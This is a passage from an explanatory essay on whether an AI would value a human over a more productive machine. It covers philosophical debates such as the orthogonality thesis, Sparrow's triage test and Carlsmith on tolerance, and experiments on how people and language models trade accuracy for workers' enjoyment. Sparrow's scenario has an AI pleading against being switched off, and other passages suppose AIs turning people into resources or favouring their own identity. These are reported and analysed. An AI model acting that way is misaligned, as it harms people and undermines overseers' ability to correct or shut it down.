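Pearce has a second argument that applies even to such a chooser. He claims nobody can fully understand agony and remain indifferent to it, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. A sadist who enjoys watching someone panic misunderstands the panic, which is not at all enjoyable for the person feeling it. If this is right, a superintelligence that fully understood people couldn't be indifferent to their suffering.

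Yudkowsky replied that an AI system whose only goal was paperclips could model human happiness and pain in complete detail, predict what people would do, and explain why they write philosophy about their feelings, without being built to feel pleasure or pain itself. He can likewise understand how a paperclip maximiser works without wanting paperclips. If fully knowing an experience required having the motives that go with it, no human could fully know what it was like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser without starting to make paperclips.

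Yudkowsky and Pearce agree that suffering is bad. Yudkowsky thinks moral statements can be true, and that a paperclip maximiser could know which ones people consider true and why. The two disagree about whether there are facts that motivate every mind that knows them. Yudkowsky says he believed in such facts in the 1990s but gave up the idea in 2003, when he came to see the compelling quality of happiness as a feature of how human brains represent their own motives.

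Pearce's conclusion depends on three claims: that understanding pain completely requires feeling it, that feeling it requires wanting it to stop, and that this want must reach whatever controls the mind's actions. Yudkowsky rejects the first claim. Readers of the exchange attacked the third by supposing that the AI simulates a suffering human so accurately that the simulation really suffers. Part of the AI would then want the pain to stop, but if that part had no access to the AI's plans, the AI would carry on as before. The second claim is also open to doubt. Pearce himself mentions that drugs can produce bliss without desire, which suggests that a feeling can occur without the motive that normally accompanies it.

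Pearce may still be right that a mind without feelings lacks some knowledge, just as people don't know what echolocation is like for a bat. But the missing knowledge would protect the human only if the chooser needed it to get resources, and the chooser can tell that 80 is more than 6 without knowing what hunger feels like. Pearce accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and people into paperclips without insight into what it was doing to them. His argument is about ideally rational minds, and he treats how anyone might become one as a separate question.

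*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes a similar point with an AI system whose goal is to win as many games of Go as possible. If told that killing all humans would be wrong, the system could agree and still ask why that should matter to someone who cares about Go. The moral truth would stop it only if moral claims express beliefs, some of those beliefs are true regardless of anyone's goals, and holding them is motivating in itself. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Pearce says his argument needs no independent moral truths, but it does need something that motivates any mind that understands it.

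### Machines that reason about their ends

People could also build machines that question their goals, whether or not every intelligent mind would. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, a CEPE computer ethics conference paper, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that designers should try. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's complaint that AI systems normally pursue fixed objectives. Like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, people rarely specify exactly what they want. Russell wants machines to pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, as the robot does in the off-switch game.

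Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. They want machines to respond to reasons for adopting one end rather than another. In their view, a machine that pursues a pointless end isn't really intelligent, however brilliant its means and even if people want that end. They don't claim that machines could have the freedom Kant thought morality requires.

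Refusing to call the original chooser intelligent doesn't make it less effective at getting resources, so this is best read as a proposal about what to build. It would remove the first premise, that the chooser's goals are fixed. The effect on the human is harder to predict. Russell's machine would defer to people about what they want, but a machine trying to find out what is good might conclude that it knows at least as much about that as the human does. If it weighed everybody's interests, it would also have to consider whether the other machine, which nets 80 units, has any.

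### Sparrow's hospital

Kant's argument covers all rational beings, so it gives humans no special place. If the more productive machine were rational in his sense, it would have dignity too, and the chooser would be deciding between two beings, neither of which could be replaced by an equivalent.

*The Turing Triage Test* (Sparrow, 2004) proposes a way to tell when a machine has the moral standing of a person. In its scenario, a fire has cut most of a hospital's power, and the senior medical officer has enough electricity to keep only one of two patients on life support, so she has to let the other die. Later, the hospital's diagnostic AI, which talks so well that callers take it for a doctor, starts drawing on the same supply because its battery is failing. She must either switch the AI off, which will destroy it permanently, or let the remaining patient die. The AI pleads with her not to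 switch it off. No other lives depend on the decision.

A machine passes the test if the second choice is about as hard a moral dilemma as the first, so that saving the machine could sometimes be reasonable. Sparrow's case resembles the original thought experiment, with one chooser, one human, one machine and too little electricity. But he removes the difference in yield, so that only the standing of the two candidates matters.

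Sparrow uses the case against a popular account of what makes someone a person. Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Michael Tooley hold that personhood depends on capacities such as reasoning, self-awareness and having long-term projects, which a being could have without being human. Sparrow argues that if engineers could build a machine with these capacities, they could keep expanding them. The machine might remember everything, plan centuries ahead, and perhaps suffer more intensely than any human can. If greater capacities gave a stronger claim to be saved, the choice would be a dilemma only briefly, and after that the medical officer would always have to save the machine. Sparrow considers this absurd and concludes that the account is wrong.

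Someone who doesn't find it absurd has no reason to follow him. The account can also avoid the result by treating the capacities as a threshold, above which everyone has equal standing and extra memory counts for nothing. Sparrow's second choice would then remain a dilemma, however clever the machine became. *Artificial Persons* (2026) draws on a threshold view of this kind. Following Kant, the political philosopher John Rawls thought persons have two moral powers, roughly the capacity to act on moral considerations and the capacity to pursue a life that fits their own values. The paper discusses whether an agent that felt nothing could have both and so count as a person.

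Sparrow's own account centres on remorse, grief and sympathy. Seeing somebody as a person partly means seeing that one could be haunted for years by having let them die. He thinks nobody can seriously feel this about a machine. His example is a machine that looks like a filing cabinet and shows pain by flashing lights. The engineer explains which pattern means pain, and people adjust how they treat the machine. Then she returns and admits she was reading the wrong manual. Sparrow says that once people start to wonder what the machine really feels, nothing about its behaviour or structure could settle the question. People don't normally have such doubts about one another, because they see pain directly in a face. He thinks even a lifelike android would fail the test once people knew what it was.

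Sparrow's account gives grounds to value the human, but not by reason alone. It holds that responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy give the idea of a person its content. Sparrow could say that a chooser that can't feel them fails to understand what it is discarding. That is close to Pearce's claim, and Yudkowsky's answer applies again. The chooser could accurately predict who would grieve for the human, and for how long, and still keep the machine.

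### Conscious beings without feelings

On Sparrow's account, a being's standing depends on the feelings it can properly arouse in others. A more common view is that standing depends on the being's own feelings, especially whether it can suffer. The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned this view by imagining conscious beings he calls Vulcans. They can think, perceive and have projects such as advancing science, but unlike the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, they never feel pleasure or pain.

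If only the capacity for pleasure and pain gave a being moral standing, it would be permissible to kill a Vulcan who is conscious but feels neither, just to get to work five minutes earlier. It would also be permissible to kill a whole planet of them to save one shrimp that can suffer. Most people would probably find this hard to accept. The natural conclusion is that a being's conscious life can matter even if nothing in it feels good or bad.

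One objection is that Vulcans who feel neither pleasure nor displeasure may be impossible. Perhaps every experience is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant, in which case a mind that felt neither would have no experiences. Killing it would then be more like shutting down a server. It is also unclear whether consciousness alone is enough to make a life valuable, because a creature whose only experience was a faint brightness doesn't seem to matter much morally. The Vulcans' lives may seem valuable because they pursue things they think worthwhile.

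If the Vulcan cases are right, a machine that can't suffer might still have moral standing, so a chooser can't dismiss it just because it doesn't mind being switched off. The chooser also has goals but no feelings, so if it is conscious, it is a kind of Vulcan too, and its projects might deserve some weight. Pearce's rule of weighing preferences by strength could then favour the chooser, if its preference for 74 more units counted as stronger than the human's preference to go on living.

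### Carlsmith on agents with different values

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, even when one doesn't share their values. He calls this being nice. On his view, if aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their way of life.

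He contrasts this with maximising a favourite kind of outcome. A utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible, and had enough power, could replace human bodies with something that produces more pleasure from the same atoms. In this respect, utilitarianism has the same problem as the paperclip maximiser. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* raises the same worry, that a powerful utilitarian AI might decide people take up too much space and energy. Pearce grants that even a superintelligence with a full understanding of feeling might convert people into matter optimised for bliss.

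Carlsmith relies on the kind of boundaries that liberal societies use. He doesn't recommend simply satisfying everybody's preferences, because some people are sadists. He imagines a group of law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips from their own property. Their neighbours may find this a waste, but they have no more right to stop it than to stop somebody collecting stamps. They would have a right to stop the group from taking other people's property or lives to make paperclips.

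He would extend this tolerance to AI systems. Excluding them just because they aren't human would be speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. He is also unusually open to respecting AI systems that aren't conscious, partly because nobody understands consciousness well enough to make respect depend on it. Aliens with different minds might fail to find in humans whatever they valued in themselves, and conclude that humans didn't count.

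The outcome for the human in the original choice then depends largely on who owns the land and energy needed for their upkeep. If the human owns these resources, a nice chooser leaves them alone, even though a machine could use them better. If the chooser owns them, the human needs a gift of 74 units. Carlsmith thinks being nice includes helping others when it takes little to do so, but this gift would use up most of what the chooser could have.

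His case doesn't rest on reason alone. He says that working out these norms probably requires specifically human values, and he doesn't claim that agents in general would arrive at them. A chooser without human values wouldn't be making a logical error.

### When both of them count

Suppose some argument of this kind works, and the chooser gives weight to any being with moral standing. The table adds a weight of 100 to the net yield for a being with full standing.

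| What the chooser gives weight to | Keeping the human | Keeping the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The human only (100) | 106 | 80 |
| The human (100) and the machine a little (20) | 106 | 100 |
| Both equally (100 each) | 106 | 180 |
| Both equally, and yield not at all | 100 | 100 |

When the two have equal standing, their weights cancel out, however large they are, and the machine comes out 74 units ahead, just as it did when the chooser cared about neither. The human needs a weight at least 74 greater than the machine's, and impartial reason can't justify that gap unless the two differ in some relevant way. A Kantian would object to adding dignity to electricity. But if both have dignity, it gives no reason to prefer the human, and the chooser might toss a coin or let the yield break the tie.

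A chooser could also favor a machine that has no standing, because other people may need what it produces. If each person needs 4 units, the machine's 80 units would support 20 people who would otherwise starve, while the human's 6 units would support only one other person. A chooser that counted every life equally would keep the machine, because that would save 20 people instead of the human and one other.

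Kantians disagree about whether numbers should decide such a case, since no person can replace another. They would object much more strongly if the chooser had to kill the human to feed the 20. Taking the human's own food would also cross Carlsmith's boundaries.

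## What people and language models choose in experiments

Researchers can't let a person starve to see who would keep the machine, so they study choices with less serious consequences. In the one closest to the thought experiment, the human keeps their job and the choice affects only the next project.

### Assigning a project to a person or an AI system

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people in the United States to imagine they were managers assigning each of a series of projects to an employee or an AI system. For each project, the manager saw two numbers. One was the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI system's, with each accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The other was how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). An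 employee who didn't get the project carried on with their usual work.

A manager might favour enjoyable work because happy employees do it better. To rule this out, Collins and colleagues told the managers that the accuracy figures already included any effect of enjoyment on effort. They also said that each project would involve a different, randomly chosen employee, so managers had little chance to earn anyone's loyalty. A manager who cared only about results should therefore have ignored the second number.

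As a group, people did not ignore it. Collins and colleagues described their choices with a logistic model, which gives the probability that a manager picks the human:

Pr(human) = σ(β₀ + β_acc × (x_h − x_AI) + β_enj × ρ)

Here x_h and x_AI are the accuracies of the human and the AI system, and ρ is the human's enjoyment. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. The weights β_acc and β_enj show how strongly accuracy and enjoyment influence the choice, and β₀ allows for a general preference for people or machines.

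In the first experiment, 200 people chose without knowing how important the projects were. The weights were 0.09 for accuracy and 0.03 for enjoyment. Suppose the AI system is 20 points more accurate and β₀ is zero. If the employee's enjoyment is 80, z is −1.8 + 2.4 = 0.6, and a manager picks the employee 65 per cent of the time. If their enjoyment is 40, z is −1.8 + 1.2 = −0.6, and that falls to 35 per cent.

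Collins and colleagues divide β_acc by β_enj to get an "exchange rate", the number of points of enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy. Calculated from the unrounded weights, it was 3.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87). So if the AI system is 10 points more accurate, managers tend to give it the project unless the employee's enjoyment is above about 35.

The exchange rate is the reciprocal of the weight w in the formula U = R + wH. Each point of enjoyment was worth about 0.29 points of accuracy to these managers, so the maximum of 100 points was worth about 29. An AI system that was 35 points more accurate, the largest gap in the experiment, would therefore usually get the project even if the employee would have loved it.

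People gave more weight to enjoyment when the employee would dislike the project, treating one point of accuracy as worth 3.01 points of enjoyment, compared with 4.05 when the employee would like it. When the employee would dislike the project, concern for them is often a reason to choose the machine. If a person is 10 points more accurate than the AI system, managers tend to give the job to the AI system once the person's enjoyment falls below about −30. This can't happen in the original thought experiment, because the human there can only lose out by not being chosen.

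In the second experiment, 600 other people also saw whether each project was of low, medium or high importance to the organisation. The last column of the table shows the largest accuracy gap that enjoyment could offset at each exchange rate.

| Stakes | Exchange rate | What 100 points of enjoyment are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 34 points of accuracy |
| Medium | 4.03 | 25 points of accuracy |
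| High | 6.11 | 16 points of accuracy |

The results are fairly reliable evidence of what people say they would do. Collins and colleagues registered their plans in advance and dropped 382 participants who failed strict checks for bots and inattention. In a small follow-up, 39 people saw sliders without numbers, and their exchange rate did not differ significantly.

But the participants earned $12 an hour whatever they chose, and no real employee got a duller job as a result. A real manager would have to explain a worse result to somebody, and could offer higher pay to make up for unpleasant work. She might also favour enjoyable projects because unhappy employees resign, which would be an instrumental reason. And since the human risked nothing worse than dull work, the figure of 3.46 doesn't measure how much weight people would put on somebody's life.

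### The same projects given to 21 language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and can produce more of it. Firms may increasingly use them to assign work or help assign it. Collins and colleagues gave 21 models from seven families nearly the same instructions the human managers received, and had each model respond to every project 40 times.

Most of the models also gave up some accuracy for the employee's enjoyment. When the stakes were unspecified, 13 of the 21 models had exchange rates that differed significantly from people's. Eight of these required more enjoyment than people did to offset a point of accuracy, with rates from about 4 to 25, and the other five required less. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker but gave enjoyment a little weight. Grok 4.20 mostly gave people a project only if they were both better at it and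 would enjoy it. Six models gave more weight to assigning employees work they would like than to sparing them work they would dislike, while people did the opposite.

The stakes affected the models' choices much more than people's. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3.2 for people and by a median of 18.1 for the models. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and 19 gave it less weight than people did at high stakes.

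Eleven models had rates above 20 at high stakes. At such a rate, enjoyment should never outweigh accuracy, because the smallest accuracy gap in the experiment was 5 points and the greatest enjoyment was 100. Five of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning version of Grok 4.20, always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted, exactly as the purely instrumental chooser would. Yet 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, so at least one of these five must have done so too. For that model, changing one word in the project description was enough to stop the employee's enjoyment from affecting its choices.

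A chooser whose concern for people never changed would make the same pattern of choices as the models, so the pattern doesn't show that the models stop caring about people when something important is at stake. Suppose a point of enjoyment is always worth a third of a unit to this chooser, while a point of accuracy is worth 1 unit on a minor project and 10 units on a major one. Its exchange rate is then 3 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy on the minor project and 30 on the major one.

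People's rate only about doubled. Perhaps they considered the high-stakes projects about twice as important as the low-stakes ones, or felt that an employee's enjoyment mattered more when the work was more important. The instructions gave no figure for how much the stakes differed, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show whether people or models were more consistent.

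The fact that a model factors enjoyment into its choices does not show that it has feelings. A few lines of code could apply the logistic formula, and nobody would say that code feels sympathy.

Collins and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that some models produce while working out an answer. All ten models for which they could do this used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted than when they agreed. This may be because comparing two considerations takes more text than recognising that both favour the same worker, so the extra tokens don't necessarily suggest an uncomfortable decision, as a longer pause might in a person. Nine of the ten models used fewer tokens at high stakes than at low stakes, which fits this explanation, since accuracy alone settled most high-stakes choices.

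### Betting on an expert or an algorithm

The managers in these experiments knew which worker was more accurate. A chooser that has to work this out for itself might get it wrong, and would then pick the less accurate worker even if its instrumental reasoning were perfect.

People tend to distrust an algorithm's predictions even when it outperforms human experts, especially once they have seen it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether language models show the same tendency. They used eight models available in mid-2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families.

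Bo and colleagues first asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, driving a truck or recommending a gift. All eight models rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. People gave similar answers in the survey from which nearly all the tasks were taken, trusting the human more on 77 per cent of them.

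Bo and colleagues then had the models place bets. A model saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on the human half the time. The models chose the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time for predictions of students' performance or reoffending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53 per cent of the time and the cardiologist 35 per cent, and otherwise expressed no preference.

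Bo and colleagues fitted a regression to these bets and repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their coefficients, converted into probabilities, give the chance that a model bets on the better predictor in a typical subject.

| Models | Human is the better predictor | Algorithm is the better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
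| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models from 2024 bet on a much worse algorithm more than two-thirds of the time. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

The thought experiment doesn't predict this preference for the machine. A chooser that wants the $100 should bet on whoever is right 90 per cent of the time. These models favoured the machine even though doing so made them less likely to win the $100, which was the only goal in the task. That is an error in reasoning rather than ruthless logic, so if a model picks a machine over a person, we can't assume that it compared their yields correctly.

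Much of the pattern had disappeared by 2026. The newer models nearly always found the better predictor, and their remaining tilt towards algorithms was statistically borderline (p = 0.06). They also didn't report distrusting algorithms. Their average ratings were close to equal, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. The inconsistency in the paper's title had roughly reversed, with the newer models favouring algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. Bo and colleagues suggest that the models had become better at reasoning and had learned from text reflecting warmer public attitudes to AI, but they didn't test either explanation.

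The two sets of experiments measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Bo and colleagues tested who models believe is more accurate, and found that they favour algorithms. Collins and colleagues tested what models do once they know who is more accurate, and found them giving up accuracy for a human's sake. A model could easily overrate machines and also give weight to an employee's enjoyment.

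### Whether models favour their own kind

A model might bet on algorithms out of something like loyalty. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) looked for such a bias between rival AI systems. In the main test, a model received a list of positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "war", and wrote one of two names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini for 98 per cent of the words.

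When the researchers connected to GPT-4o directly, without the website's opening instructions, the preference vanished and the figure was 53 per cent, no better than chance. Those instructions apparently tell the model that it is ChatGPT, and without them it didn't reliably identify itself. Lehr and colleagues therefore supplied an identity themselves. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 94 per cent of the words when told that it was ChatGPT, and for 0.2 per cent when told that it was Gemini.

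Models showed similar effects when they evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technologies. All of these comparisons were between AI systems, so they don't establish that models prefer AI systems to people. But if a single sentence can reverse which system a model favours, it might also affect how the model chooses between a machine and a human. Collins and colleagues asked the models to imagine being a manager at an organisation. A model told instead that it was the AI worker's designer, or the employee's union representative, might have had a different exchange rate.

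### Inferring a goal from a choice

The chooser's goals are known in the thought experiment, but researchers have to infer a language model's goals from what it does. That inference is weak here, because several quite different goals would produce the same exchange rate.

Suppose a model gives a project to an employee who is 5 points less accurate than the AI system but would enjoy the work. The model might have the employee's welfare among its goals. It might be predicting what a decent manager would say, since people often describe how decent managers behave in the text it learned from. Or it might be guessing which answer the person asking would like, since companies often train models to do that. All three explanations would look the same in the data, but they would have very different consequences if the model became powerful and had no manager to imitate and nobody to please.

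Lehr and colleagues partly addressed a similar problem, whether models that favour their assigned identity are only playing a part. If they were, an instruction to be neutral and unbiased should have stopped them, but Gemini's preference remained unchanged. This counts against deliberate play-acting, although a habit learned from human writing could also survive such an instruction. For the assignment of projects, it would help to vary the wording or tell the model that its employer wants only accuracy. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that future research should use a wider range of prompts.

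The experiments provide evidence about the original argument's sixth premise, that only yield matters to the chooser, but they can't show that the argument's logic is wrong. For people, this premise is false, at least when they imagine a choice that affects somebody's working day. For most of the models, it is false at low stakes and close to true at high stakes.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

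People's choices also depend on how researchers describe the machine. In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) gave adults a moral dilemma in which they could save a group of injured people by sacrificing one individual. The individual was a human, a robot with humanlike features or a robot that was plainly a machine. Some scenarios included a story in which the robot was compassionate, or had its own thoughts and experiences.

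*Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from LMU, the Munich university of one of the researchers, reports that people were less willing to sacrifice the robot the more human it seemed. Many participants were ready to sacrifice the injured people to spare a robot with supposed emotions. The press release gives no figure for "many", and the researchers' own conclusion is more restrained. The legal scholar Kamil Mamak quotes it in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*: people who attribute feelings to robots "become less likely to sacrifice this robot to save a group of human beings". That could be true even if a large majority still sacrificed it.

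The participants had no reason to think the robot produced more of anything, so yield can't explain their reluctance. Markus Paulus, one of the researchers, thinks they attributed a certain moral status to it. Sari Nijssen likewise concludes that people give robots moral value under certain conditions, in *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a release about the same experiment. The stories may instead have made sacrificing the robot feel unpleasant to people who would have denied that it had moral value.

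Both researchers worry that making robots humanlike could interfere with their purpose of helping people. Mamak worries that sparing the robot could be a crime. Legal systems rank human life highest among the values they protect, and some punish people who fail to save someone they could have saved. He considers requiring manufacturers to mark robots clearly, because a driver may have only seconds to tell a robot from a pedestrian. A chooser that feared prosecution would have a reason to save the humans, whatever it felt about the robot.

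Some related experiments have used real robots instead of imaginary dilemmas. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* describes one in which people had to strike a bug-shaped robot with a hammer. They hesitated more if they had read a story about its preferences and experiences. The paper mentions that an emotional response to a robot may make the thought that it is "just a robot" less prominent, which could explain the hesitation.

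Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, studied how people treat robots that simulate distress with sad eyes, trembling arms and pitiful sounds. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that people felt guiltier about mistreating such a robot. They were also more likely to do a boring task instead of shaking it, according to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*. Wieringa warns that companies could exploit this sympathy for profit.

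These experiments support the idea that people respond to a robot's apparent feelings, but they don't repeat the sacrifice dilemma. Someone who accepts a few minutes of boredom for a robot gives it some weight, but she might not let a person come to harm for it. The soldiers who grieved for their bomb-disposal robots had much more at stake, and they said their feelings didn't affect how they used the robots.
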